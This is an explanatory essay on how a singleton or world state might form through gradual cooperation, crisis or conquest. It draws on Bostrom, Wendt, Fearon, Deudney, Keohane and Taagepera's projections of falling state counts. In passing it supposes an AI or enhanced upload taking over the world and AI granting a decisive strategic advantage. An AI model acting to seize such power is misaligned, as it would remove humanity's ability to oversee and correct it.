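# How a singleton or global political order could form: gradual cooperation, crisis and conquest

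## What is a singleton, and by what routes could one form?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. He used it in print in 2002 and again in a short note written in 2005 and published in 2006. No singleton exists today, because the world's nearly two hundred sovereign states have no common authority above them.

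Plans for uniting humanity under one authority are much older than the word "singleton". Dante argued for a universal monarch in the early fourteenth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces the idea back to ancient China, India, Greece and Rome. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, atomic scientists lobbied for a world federation that would control atomic energy. How such an order could form is a separate question from whether it is desirable. States might build a common authority gradually, through successive agreements, a war or disaster might push them into it, or one power might defeat the others.

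### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) says that the agency at the top of a singleton could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It could also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation were close enough to interfere.

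Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) shows more clearly why he wanted the concept, which he uses there in an argument about evolution. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve fast. Minds that spent some of their resources on unproductive things that humans value, which he calls "hobbies", would be outcompeted by minds that did not. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everybody else, but it would then be outcompeted by societies without the tax. The protection may therefore work only if there is a single independent agent at the top. Bostrom offered this as a suggestive story, not a rigorous proof. It describes a coordination problem, in which separate actors, each choosing for itself, reach a result that is worse for all of them than one they could have agreed on. Factories face the same problem when those that spend money to keep the air clean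 lose business to those that do not.

In the 2006 note, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine, if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. It could also be an "upload" (a human mind transferred to a computer) that had enhanced itself to superintelligence and taken over the world. Two other examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to hold the same basic values, and the "agency" consists of those values and the people who hold them. In the other, a moral code spreads because it requires followers to treat one another better than outsiders. Once enough people follow the code and can check on one another, outsiders gain by adopting it too. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is detailed enough to steer world society towards common goals.

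These last two cases do not fit the definition easily. A world of like-minded societies has no treasury and no police, so it can protect its supremacy only if its shared values are enough to defeat any later dissenter. Both cases better fit a looser test from Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the subject. That test requires humanity to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

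World government is a narrower idea than a singleton. The international lawyer Richard Falk, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives it four minimum features: compulsory third-party settlement of all disputes, general disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some centralised leadership. The moral code has none of these as offices or institutions. A superintelligent machine might have them in effect, but Bostrom imagines it as almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions. A singleton need not resemble a large bureaucracy or impose one way of life. It could include many different people and groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, and elected representatives could set its goals.

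Bostrom treats world government as one type of singleton among many, but a feeble one would not qualify. The philosopher John Rawls, following Kant, feared that a world government which avoided despotism would rule a fragile empire full of civil strife. Such a government would lack the power to protect its own supremacy. The political theorist Alexander Wendt describes a borderline case, a "universal supranational authority" that makes binding decisions about the collective use of force while states keep their own armies, cultures and local politics. He does not think it would need to be a government, if that means one body under a leader with the last word. It would meet Bostrom's condition on threats if its decisions bound the strongest members in practice. It is harder to say whether it would control enough of taxation and territory, because Bostrom sets no threshold.

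### Four arrangements that fall short

The United Nations has nearly universal membership but lacks both powers. It depends on its members' contributions because it cannot tax anyone. Its Security Council can order binding measures, but each of the five permanent members can veto them, so the organisation cannot compel the states most able to threaten it.

The European Union covers a smaller area but has more power over its members. It has supranational authority, which means that it can bind member states even when they vote against a decision. On many subjects, a majority of member governments can pass a law that applies to all of them. The Union is not a singleton because it covers only part of the world, but it would not be one even if it covered the whole world. Any member may leave, as Britain did in 2020, so the Union cannot prevent an internal threat to its integrity. Its control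 over taxation is also limited, because tax measures generally need every government's agreement.

In 1945 the United States had the world's largest economy and its only atomic bombs. It held a kind of hegemony, the dominance of one state over others that remain formally independent. But it did not tax or govern the Soviet Union, whose army stood in the middle of Europe, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from testing its own atomic bomb in 1949. A singleton would have needed to be able to prevent that test.

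An international regime is the set of agreed rules and bodies through which states manage one subject. The standard academic definition, from the political scientist Stephen Krasner's *Structural causes and regime consequences* (1982), covers principles and norms as well as formal rules, provided the parties' expectations converge on them. The core of the ozone regime is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty that every member of the United Nations has joined. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already on the Protocol's list, and the new limits bind even the states that voted against them. This is real supranational authority, but it covers only substances such as refrigerants and solvents. The Protocol gives no control over territory or general taxation, and a party can withdraw after giving notice.

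For some dangers, a good treaty may be enough. How much common authority a danger calls for depends partly on how many violations the world can survive. Bostrom remarked in *Existential Risks* that imperfect enforcement may be all the world needs for ozone-destroying chemicals. A few smuggled tonnes of refrigerant delay the ozone layer's recovery without undoing it. But he added that a single breach of a ban on self-replicating destructive machines could be fatal.

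### Anarchy, and why promises fail

All four arrangements exist in what scholars of international relations call anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states rather than disorder. The definitions collected in *Twenty Common Definitions of “Anarchy”*, an appendix to an article on the concept, refer to the lack of a government, sovereign, higher authority or enforcer, not to chaos. Some scholars doubt that the concept deserves its central place. Helen Milner, in *The assumption of anarchy in international relations theory*, questioned the sharp line it draws between politics inside states and politics among them. States can cooperate under anarchy, as the ozone treaty shows, but Keohane (1982) argued in *The demand for international regimes* that if conflict is the rule, lasting patterns of cooperation are what most need explaining.

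The chief obstacle is the commitment problem, which is that parties cannot make a bargain binding when nobody can enforce it on them later. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, reached it by asking why rational states fight at all. War harms both sides, so two rational states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. As an invented example, suppose that two states dispute a province worth 100 to each, that each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and that each would lose 20 in the fighting, win or lose. Each expects 30 from war (half of 100, less 20), so both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 30.

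Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why states still fight. The first is that they know things about their own strength and resolve that others do not, and have reasons to bluff. The second is that they cannot always commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose that one of the two states is growing, and in ten years would win such a war four times out of five. It would then expect 60 from fighting and its neighbour would expect nothing, so the neighbour would have to accept almost any terms. Both states would gain today if the growing one could bind itself never to press that advantage. But nobody can enforce such a promise, so the neighbour may decide to fight while its chances are still even. Powell (2006) also emphasizes commitment, arguing that under anarchy states may be unable to bind themselves and may also have reasons to break their promises.

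A common authority strong enough to enforce agreements would remove this obstacle, but states would have to agree to create it while still under anarchy, with no one to enforce that agreement. A state that gives up its weapons or its taxing power to a new body has to trust whoever comes to control that body, because no higher authority can hold it to its promises. Soviet leaders reasoned much like this after 1945. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they rejected every Western plan for world government as a way to impose American capitalism on the world. Even if they were wrong about the motives behind the plans, no wording would have reassured them, since no one could have enforced it.

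### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He calls the question open but thinks the hypothesis is "more likely true than not".

Bostrom gives several reasons for this. Social organisation has historically grown larger, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to today's regional alliances and international bodies. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and artificial intelligence could all make a singleton easier to create, although cryptography could make a strongly centralised one harder. A breakthrough in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) might also give one agency a lead large enough to stop everybody else from catching up, which later writers call a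 decisive strategic advantage. Finally, if only a singleton can solve certain problems, and these problems become more pressing, then "broad support for the creation of a singleton could gradually develop". A catastrophe that exposed the danger of failing to coordinate, such as a war fought with weapons of mass destruction, "could accelerate such a development". As evidence, he cites the League of Nations and the United Nations, which both grew out of world wars.

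The argument from trend is weaker than it looks because its steps differ in kind. A chiefdom or a nation state commands the people inside it. An alliance or an international organisation mostly depends on its members' continuing consent, so it does not clearly succeed the nation state as the nation state succeeded the city-state. For the trend to end in a singleton, the newest bodies would have to acquire powers that most of them lack. The argument from demand also has a gap, because people can badly need an institution and still be unable to found it, for the reasons Fearon gives. Bostrom also allows for resistance if the costs and risks of creating a singleton exceed its benefits. However, the hypothesis is a weaker claim than a prediction of world government, since it sets no date and converging values would satisfy it as well as conquest. "More likely true than not" is therefore a milder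 claim than it first sounds, and a century without a singleton would hardly refute it.

Bostrom sees serious arguments for and against a singleton. It could end arms races, prevent a wasteful race to colonise space, keep a single state or small elite from using a technological lead to seize most of the world's resources, and redirect evolution away from outcomes that nobody values. But if a singleton went bad, all of civilisation would go bad with it. When one state among many stagnates or turns tyrannical, others may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or give its people a better model to copy, and a bad singleton would have no such neighbours. A singleton might also have heavy bureaucratic costs, and trying to create one by force in a world with other strong powers could be a disaster. Bostrom notes that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too, and that a good singleton might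 deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to guard against stagnation.

### Slow or sudden, by consent or by force

Routes to a singleton can differ in pace and in consent, two separate distinctions that are mixed together when a "peaceful, gradual" path is contrasted with a "violent, sudden" one. History has examples of every combination of pace and consent, though none on a global scale.

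| | By consent | By force |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | European states have pooled powers by treaty since they founded the Coal and Steel Community in 1951 | Rome brought the Mediterranean under its rule over more than two centuries |
| Sudden | Thirteen American states exchanged a loose league for a federal government between 1787 and 1790 | The state of Qin conquered its six remaining Chinese rivals between 230 and 221 BCE |

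Commenting in 1756 on a plan for a European league of princes, Rousseau wrote that "No Federation could ever be established except by a revolution", and feared that the upheaval might do more harm at once than the league would prevent for ages. His dilemma is less general than he supposed if unions can also form quickly by ratification or slowly by treaty. Twentieth-century writers disagreed about whether a global order could form by consent. James Burnham held that a world state could arise only through imperial conquest, while David Mitrany put his hopes in "a spreading web of international activities and agencies".

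Kant's view, set out in 1784, is harder to classify. He thought repeated wars would drive states to enter a federation, a step that reason could have recommended without the wars. Violence pushes the states to act, but the process is slow and they join willingly. A shock can therefore cause a new order without determining how fast it grows or whether its members agree to it.

Consent also comes in degrees. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom imagines that a laboratory has just built an advanced molecular assembler, and that others will soon be able to make devices that could destroy the biosphere. He hopes most nations would willingly accept temporary limits and close monitoring. The coalition would pressure those that refused, and use force as a last resort. Most members of such a regime would consent, but a few would be coerced. Even with the self-enforcing moral code, a late adopter who joins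 because outsiders fare badly agrees to it from a poor bargaining position.

A singleton could form by three routes. On the gradual route, common authority grows through a series of agreements, none of which depends on a sudden shock. On the crisis route, common authority emerges or sharply expands because of a war, a disaster or a near-disaster. On the dominance route, one actor becomes strong enough to impose an order on the rest, quickly or slowly. Real cases often mix these routes. For example, a victor may write the peace terms after a great war, or governments in a crisis may adopt a plan that officials had prepared over many years.

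Four questions help to pull the routes apart in a particular case.

1. Did a shock come first? Dates can settle the order of events, but they cannot show that the shock was the cause. Shocks that led to no new authority are evidence as well, and histories of successful institutions tend to leave them out.
2. Was the design ready beforehand? If leaders took a finished plan off the shelf, then the patient work of earlier years deserves part of the credit that usually goes to the crisis.
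3. What authority did the members hand over? A body may only give advice, or it may make rules that each state is free to refuse. A stronger one binds states that voted against its decisions. Taxes and armed force are further along still, and only there does an order begin to approach Bostrom's two powers.
4. Did it last? Years of survival are a poor measure by themselves, because an institution can live long if nobody ever defies it. The better evidence comes from the first time that a powerful member wanted to disobey or leave.

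## Do theories of international politics predict a world state?

Most theories of international politics treat anarchy as a lasting condition. Realists hold that it forces states to put their own security first, and expect rivalry and war to continue. Liberals give more weight to trade, democracy and international institutions, and expect more peace, though still among sovereign states. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, argued that anarchy will eventually lead to a world state. If he is right, states will at some point form one even though Fearon's commitment problem seems to rule it out.

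### Wendt's two forces

Wendt starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence within a society. A world state would hold that monopoly globally. Before one could form, states would have to stop seeing one another as physical threats, treat an attack on any of them as an attack on all, and accept a common procedure for making binding decisions about the use of force. He thinks the European Union is already not far from meeting these conditions within its own region.

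He means "inevitable" roughly in the sense that a puppy will become a dog unless disease or death interrupts, even though it does not aim to. In his theory, states likewise need not want a world state to end up with one, because every other arrangement among them is unstable and eventually gives way. A war that destroyed civilisation would interrupt this process for ever, so the theory shows at most that a world state is inevitable if humanity survives.

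The pressure from above comes from the growing damage that war does. Under anarchy, a fearful state arms itself even if it has no aggressive plans, and its neighbours arm in response. A technological lead can win wars, so some states seek one and the rest must copy them or risk defeat. Weapons therefore grow more destructive over time. Wendt then draws on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who argued that the destructiveness of weapons determines how large a state must be to protect its people. Gunpowder and artillery helped strong European rulers absorb weaker neighbours in the late Middle Ages. Nuclear missiles can cross any frontier and destroy even a large state in a single attack, which suggests that only a global authority could now provide security.

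Wendt does not think this pressure is enough, for two reasons. The first, which comes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, is that a state that starts a nuclear war cannot expect to survive it, so the threat of retaliation deters attack. States may then prefer a nuclear stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. The second is a gap in Thomas Hobbes's argument that people should obey a sovereign because life without one is so dangerous. The argument gives people a good reason to obey an existing state, but it does not explain how frightened people who distrust one another could create one, or who would protect the new state's soldiers and police from each other.

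Wendt tries to fill this gap with pressure from below. People and groups want recognition, which means they want others to accept that they have a legitimate standing that limits how they may be treated. He distinguishes thin recognition, which is equal status under law, from thick recognition, which is respect for whatever makes someone special, such as virtue or the rank of a great power. Only the desire for thin recognition can be satisfied permanently. Following Hegel, he argues that unequal recognition does not last. Those who lack it resist, which makes them hard to control, and the master gains little from the esteem of a slave whose judgement he does not respect. When two parties recognise each other as equals, they also begin to see themselves as a "we", and in time they will make sacrifices for the group.

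The theory addresses the commitment problem through this change of identity, since parties that care about one another have less desire to exploit a bargain later. This is also the part of the theory with the weakest evidence. Wendt cites NATO's survival after the Cold War and the coalition that fought the 1991 Gulf War, but self-interest under American leadership could explain both.

### The five stages

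Wendt sets out the path to a world state in five stages:

1. In a system of states, each government treats the others as enemies without rights. A much stronger state conquers its neighbour, and a long run of conquests could even produce a world empire, but its subjects would eventually break away unless the conqueror accepted them as equals. Evenly matched states wear each other down until they agree to mutual recognition. He sees the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 as roughly such a case.
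2. In a society of states, governments accept one another's sovereignty and no longer fight to destroy each other, though they still fight for territory and other gains. Better weapons make these wars more expensive. They also kill citizens whose own state is in no danger of disappearing, so citizens have less reason to accept the sacrifice and push their leaders towards peaceful settlement.
3. In a world society, states settle their disputes without violence and respect individuals across borders. But nobody has promised to help a victim, and a revolution could bring an aggressive government to power somewhere. Suppose that A and B live in peace and C threatens B. If C conquered B, A would have a hostile army on a border that had been safe, so A has a reason to defend B.
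4. Under collective security, every state defends every other. Each still keeps its sovereignty, however, and so may leave and rearm. It also keeps the right to decide that outsiders no longer count and may be killed, even if it has promised never to use that right.
5. In a world state, a common authority enforces everybody's recognition. Members lose the freedom to make war and to secede.

The order of the stages is logical, and history need not follow it exactly. States may skip a stage, solve several problems at once, or fall back to an earlier stage, as they did in the Second World War.

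War is the main driver of the first three transitions. States move from the first stage to the second because neither side can win without unbearable losses, from the second to the third because limited wars have become too destructive, and from the third to the fourth because they fear an aggressor. By the last transition, the members already live in peace and defend one another, so the cause must be different. Wendt argues that recognition which depends on another's goodwill is not really recognition, so people will keep struggling until a world state can enforce it. This argument comes close to making its conclusion true by definition, and many people and governments seem content with respect that no court could compel.

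Wendt admits that great powers have the least to gain from the last step to a world state, but he argues that the threat of violence will push them to take it. He expects destructive weapons to spread until small states and armed groups can threaten the strong (he names North Korea and al-Qaeda), and he thinks weaker states may federate into new rivals. Great powers will then find it safer to accept a common system of law. They could also respond with deterrence, sanctions and efforts to stop the weapons from spreading. The United States has relied on these measures since North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. Twenty years is a short test of a theory about centuries, but so far the threat has not led the United States to accept a common system of law.

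In Wendt's theory, a world state forms in many steps over a long time, and shocks speed up the process. Wendt says that the memory of two world wars helped European integration, and he suggests that a regional nuclear war might do the same for the world. He also allows conquest as a shortcut, if the conqueror then treats the conquered as equals. Because the theory is compatible with gradual cooperation, crisis and conquest, it gives little help in choosing between them.

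It is also hard to see what evidence would count against Wendt's theory. He treats the long-run fall in the number of independent communities as support. He also counts the twentieth-century increase in states through decolonisation as support, because people whom the empires had denied recognition could now join a larger body freely. Each claim is reasonable by itself, but together they mean that both mergers and splits count in the theory's favour. He proposes other tests, such as the histories of existing states and computer simulations, but concedes that none would be decisive.

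Wendt's guess at a date needs even more caution. In a January 2003 draft, he expected a world state within 100 years. In the article published that December, he changed the figure to "100–200(?) years". Jebari and Adler (2025) give it as about 200 in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper for Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies. Wendt gives no calculation for the number in either version of the article, and he writes in both that his argument doesn't depend on it.

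### What is left for people to decide?

Wendt was a founder of constructivism, which holds that shared ideas shape what states want and whom they fear, and that these can therefore change. He coined its best-known phrase, "anarchy is what states make of it". Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, thought that Wendt had abandoned this position by calling a world state inevitable. Death may be beyond human will, Shannon wrote, but very little else is, and the formation of a world state is not. If people choose their identities, they might keep choosing national ones forever. Calling a world state inevitable also distracts from the more useful question of which conditions would make one possible.

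Wendt had anticipated the complaint in his article. He argued that many paths lead to the same end and that people choose among them, so they remain responsible for how much suffering occurs along the way. A world state, in his view, would take away the freedom to make war but would let its members do things together that they could never do under anarchy. He also warned that faith in an inevitable future can be used to justify atrocities, and cited Nazism and Bolshevism as examples. In his reply to Shannon, Wendt again defended the idea of a large-scale process with its own direction, which people's choices start and sustain but no particular choice can ultimately divert.

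That answers the charge that people do nothing in the theory. But it doesn't explain why they should keep choosing in one direction, and many historical processes have momentum without leading to a particular end. Shannon's objection still stands on this point.

States may also fight over a common identity. In June 2016 a joint declaration by Russia and China on promoting international law stressed the equal sovereignty of states and condemned intervention in their internal affairs. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to withdraw from Ukraine. Washington and Moscow each claimed afterwards to be defending international law and a stable world order against the other. Both spoke for a universal "we", but this brought them no closer. Wendt can reply that the world is still at an early stage. The 2016 declaration is a harder problem for him, because governments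 can cite their recognition as sovereign equals as a reason to refuse any authority above them.

### Kant, Hegel and Waltz: anarchy as the end point

According to Wendt, Hegel thought that the struggle for recognition turns individuals into citizens of a state, but that states remain self-sufficient and can still legitimately go to war with one another. Kant was more hopeful. He expected repeated wars to lead to a peaceful federation of republics. In 1784 he seemed willing to give the federation powers of enforcement, but by *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he had settled on a voluntary league, which he regarded as second best.

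Wendt finds three doubts about a world state in Kant: that nobody could enforce authority over the whole globe, that states would refuse to give up their sovereignty, and that a world state would be despotic. Modern communications and weapons have largely removed the first doubt. Wendt answers the second by pointing to the growth of a common identity, so his answer is only as strong as that part of his theory. On despotism, he argues that a world state which denied its people equality would not last, since they would keep struggling against it. Yet he grants that very unequal states have survived for long periods, and a despotic world state might survive even longer because it would have no free neighbours.

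Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist of the late twentieth century, thought that anarchy preserves itself. As Wendt summarises the theory, states that fail to balance against a growing power tend to disappear, so the states that remain are those that do balance. Whenever one of them comes close to dominating the rest, the others combine to stop it. No statesman has to intend this. Waltz and Wendt explain outcomes in much the same way, by the behaviour that the structure of the system rewards and punishes, but they reach opposite conclusions. Waltz assumes that states mainly want security and keep separate identities, while Wendt thinks the costs of war eventually change those identities. If identities do not change, Waltz's conclusion is the more natural one.

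### Nuclear weapons without a world empire

Some realists thought that nuclear weapons had broken this pattern. Jebari and Adler cite James Burnham's 1947 argument that they would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire with a monopoly on them. Almost eighty years later, nine states have nuclear weapons and neither outcome has occurred. Kavka's point about deterrence helps to explain why. Either could still happen, but Burnham did not allow for a long stand-off in which several powers can destroy each other and none can safely disarm the rest.

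Deudney agrees that a state can no longer protect its people on its own. He once compared states in the nuclear age to eggs, whose shells a determined attacker can easily break. But he rejects a central world state as the remedy because it would concentrate the means of destruction in one place. In the version of his alternative that Jebari and Adler described in 2019, states would reduce their weapons but keep enough to deter an attack. They would also store the parts of their arsenals separately, slow down any decision to use them, and divide control so that several independent authorities had to agree. In a hypothetical example, a country might store warheads far from its missiles, under locks that its own officers could not open without foreign inspectors.

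Deudney thinks that such a regime would end anarchy, because even the strongest states would depend on it for their security. It is doubtful that the regime would be a singleton. It could prevent some of the gravest threats by giving no one final authority, but it would have no general control over taxation or territory. Wendt notes that Deudney claims only that integration is probable, since a need for global security does not guarantee that anyone will provide it.

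### Institutions, interests and oceans

According to Jebari and Adler, Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* that standing institutions help governments cooperate by making agreements easier to reach. They give governments a place to negotiate, reveal what others are doing and track who has complied. Such an institution is much harder to found than to maintain, so states tend to stay with the one they have, even after the power that sponsored it has declined. Concern for reputation, the spread of ideas and changes in national law then tie states more closely to the rules.

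This gives the gradual route a plausible mechanism, because each agreement makes the next one a little easier to reach. But an institution that saves governments money and trouble can grow for decades without any government handing over its army. Wendt also points out that liberal forecasts are conditional. They predict that cooperation will grow if states uphold their institutions, trade deepens and democracy spreads, but the theory doesn't guarantee that these conditions will be met.

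John Mearsheimer, a realist who thinks great powers constantly seek more power in order to survive, doubts that institutions have much independent power. As Jebari and Adler describe his views, institutions reflect the interests of their strongest members, and a state that values its sovereignty will not submit to a tool of another state. Mearsheimer also thinks that nobody can conquer the world. A great power may dominate its own region, but what he calls the "stopping power of water" makes it extremely hard to send armies across oceans and hold distant territory against another great power.

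Jebari and Adler answer the second argument by pointing to technology. The British Empire came closest to global dominance but could not impose its will on major powers far from Europe, whereas a future hegemon would have nuclear-powered fleets, weapons in space, long-range drones and cyber attacks. This weakens the argument from oceans, though perhaps by less than they suppose. Rivals can acquire the same technology, and being able to bomb a country across an ocean within hours is not enough to govern a hostile population there. Nuclear weapons would also be a barrier to conquest between countries that share a land border. Jebari and Adler set Mearsheimer's first argument aside, noting only that liberals dispute it, which is a serious omission in a forecast that relies heavily on institutions.

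### Can rival theories support one forecast?

Jebari and Adler draw on these theories to ask whether the risk of human extinction will fall. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant each century, the chance of such a catastrophe over ten centuries would be about 84 per cent. A global order that prevented wars between great powers could lower the risk, so they ask whether one is likely to appear. They find that realist, constructivist and liberal writers have all predicted one.

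They call it a "world system of governance" and define it as a system that would greatly reduce the risk of war between states, have an authority that its members accept as legitimate for settling disputes, and make cooperation much easier. A world state or a close union of sovereign states would qualify. They think one of these forms will probably emerge, more likely within a few centuries than a few millennia, but do not say which. Besides the theories, they point to the growth of international law since the 1970s and to a rise in world trade from about 25 per cent of global output in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022.

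Neither trend measures authority over force. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Among the institutions they list is the International Criminal Court, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined. The theories themselves expect very different things:

| Theory | Outcome | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Wendt | A world state with a monopoly on legitimate force | Gradual, with wars speeding it up; conquest possible |
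| Kant | A voluntary federation of republics | Gradual, under the pressure of repeated wars |
| Burnham | World empire or ruin | Dominance, in the shadow of a nuclear crisis |
| Deudney | Mutual restraint of nuclear weapons without a central state | Agreement, with or without a crisis |
| Keohane | More and stronger institutions among sovereign states | Gradual |
| Waltz, Mearsheimer | Continued anarchy | None |

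Agreement between theories is stronger evidence when they reach the same conclusion from different premises. Wendt's account of the growing destructiveness of war comes largely from Deudney, so the realist and constructivist theories that Jebari and Adler cite share an important premise. The agreement also depends on which realists they chose. Deudney and Burnham expected nuclear weapons to transform world politics, while Waltz and Mearsheimer, who are more typical realists, did not expect them to end anarchy.

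The overall forecast also depends on how the theories are combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that realism implies a 10 per cent chance of a world system of governance, constructivism 80 per cent and liberalism 60 per cent. If exactly one of the three is correct, and each is equally likely to be, the overall chance is the average, 50 per cent. If they describe separate causes that can all operate in the same world, and any one would be enough, the chance that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4, or about 7 per cent, so the overall chance is about 93 per cent.

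The truth lies between these cases. Trade and the fear of war can push governments towards cooperation at the same time. But Keohane and Mearsheimer contradict each other on whether institutions can restrain a powerful state that wants to disobey. The forecast depends largely on which of them is right, so it should stay closer to the average than to the higher figure.

The theories also conflict about permanence. Jebari and Adler's forecast requires an order that lasts, and they reply to doubts about its stability by quoting each school on the outcome it prefers. But if Wendt is right that only a world state is stable, then the liberals' union of sovereign states is a temporary stage. If Deudney is right, a central world state would itself be dangerous. Each theory that supports one version of the forecast is therefore evidence that another version would not last. Together, the theories support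 only a much weaker claim, that several strong pressures favour more global cooperation than exists today. Such cooperation could increase greatly without producing a singleton.

### Coordination without a monopoly on force

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* distinguishes a world government from strong multilateral coordination, which helps show how a world state differs from a close union. The paper is about futures that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is the historical example. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farming groups won the fights over territory and their way of life spread. A world government could stop such a process by using its monopoly on force to ban a practice that gave competitors an advantage. Strong multilateral coordination might also stop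 it, if separate powers agreed on limits and enforced them on one another with no government above them.

Assadi illustrates the second possibility with the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, whom the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered places. They drew lots for a starting place, and every day each boat moved along by one. The fishers watched one another, and no outside authority had to enforce the rules. The case is encouraging, but a secret weapons laboratory on another continent is much harder to watch than these boats, which worked so close together that each crew would notice at once if another had taken its place.

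The two arrangements can be hard to tell apart. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, and a worldwide body of that kind would raise the same doubt. Assadi would call global bodies a world government if they could enforce their decisions directly, by using force against members that defy them. At present they mostly offer or withhold benefits, as when the International Atomic Energy Agency refuses help with civilian nuclear power to a country that it finds is trying to build a bomb. The change to a world government could be gradual or sudden, and would probably involve both consent and force. It could also come from a movement that nobody now expects. An observer in the year 600 asking which state would unite the Middle East and North Africa would have considered Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise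 of Islam.

States that coordinate without a government still have to overcome the commitment problem. Assadi points out that a settlement can make the problem worse, because a country that receives the larger share of disputed resources may use them to grow stronger and then demand more. One remedy is for each side to deposit a large sum in advance and lose it if it breaks the agreement. Jon Hovi and his colleagues have proposed this for environmental treaties. It would deter small breaches better than large ones, because a state that expected to dominate its rival could accept losing the deposit. Somebody would also have to hold the money where neither side could seize it.

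A more speculative remedy is for the rivals to build a machine together that enforces their treaty automatically, but they would then have to trust the machine. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for an imaginary nuclear inspection. The code had to look legitimate to expert readers while secretly helping one side cheat. The winning program could pass an object with only a tiny amount of nuclear material as a genuine warhead. A country that planted such code could dismantle fakes in front of the inspectors and keep its real weapons.

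## Does the falling number of states point to a single one?

Bostrom supports the singleton hypothesis partly by pointing out that political units have grown larger throughout history. The journalist Robert Wright made this trend central to his book *Nonzero* (2000). He argued that new technologies keep giving groups more to gain from cooperation, and that political organisation grows to secure those gains, eventually on a global scale. The futurist James Hughes draws on Wright to make a similar argument in Gizmodo's *When Will We Finally Have a World Government*. The long-run trend is real, but the number of states has risen over the last century.

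### From half a million villages to 193 states

In a 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, Carneiro estimated that the number of independent political units peaked at about half a million around 1500 BCE. Most were single villages. Villages kept splitting and founding new ones, but larger units absorbed villages faster than new ones appeared, and by 2005 there were 193 states.

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro had worked among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, a self-governing village of about 145 people. Their farming was more productive than the Inca's, who ruled some ten million, so a food surplus could not be enough to create a state. He thought the difference lay in what happened after a war. In Amazonia, a defeated village could move away and clear another piece of forest. On the coast of Peru, villages lay in narrow river valleys between desert, mountains and sea. Once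 a valley was full, the losers had to stay and submit. Villages became chiefdoms this way, and the stronger chiefdoms conquered others until they formed small kingdoms. Carneiro found similar natural barriers around the Nile, in the Valley of Mexico and on Crete.

By this reasoning, the whole Earth is now like a closed valley, because a defeated people has no empty land to move to. But unlike the Peruvian villages, a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an invader even as it loses.

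In 1978 Carneiro projected that the number of political units would fall to one around the year 2300. In an interview printed with the 2005 lecture, he called the trend irresistible but said a world state would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands".

### Giving large states more weight

A simple count treats Tuvalu and China as equals. The political scientist Rein Taagepera uses an "effective number" instead, a measure that he and a colleague had developed for counting political parties. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

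N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one state's share of the world's land or people. If three states hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the squares of their shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. These add up to 0.38, and one divided by 0.38 is about 2.6, whereas three equal states would give exactly 3.

Squaring gives large states most of the weight. If the smallest of the three broke into ten equal pieces, the simple count would rise from 3 to 12, but the effective number would rise only to 2.9. If the largest broke in half instead, the count would rise to 4 and the effective number to 3.9. This makes the effective number useful for ancient history, because researchers can get a reasonable figure without knowing about every village in 3000 BCE.

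Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, measured areas from historical atlases and combined them with estimates of past populations. By area, the effective number fell over 5,000 years from perhaps a million to 24. By population, it fell from about a thousand to 15. He fitted each series with an exponential curve, which assumes that the number falls by a constant percentage every year:

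- By area, N = 1300 × e^(−0.0019t)
- By population, N = 31 × e^(−0.0008t)

In both formulas, t is the calendar year. The first number halves about every 365 years and reaches one around 3800. The second halves about every 870 years and reaches one around 4300.

*How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) moved these dates to about 3700 by area and 5000 by population. *How Top States Have Become Larger* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) used a second method, extending the growth of the largest state's share of the world's area and population until it reached 100%, and got about 4400 by area and 5300 by population. Taagepera and Nemčok think a single state is "highly unlikely much ahead of 3000".

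Earlier researchers had made similar projections. In a 1967 article, Raoul Naroll gave even odds of a world state by 2200. He assumed that there would always be a state as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991. In 1973, Louis Marano projected that the largest empire would cover all the world's land by about 3500.

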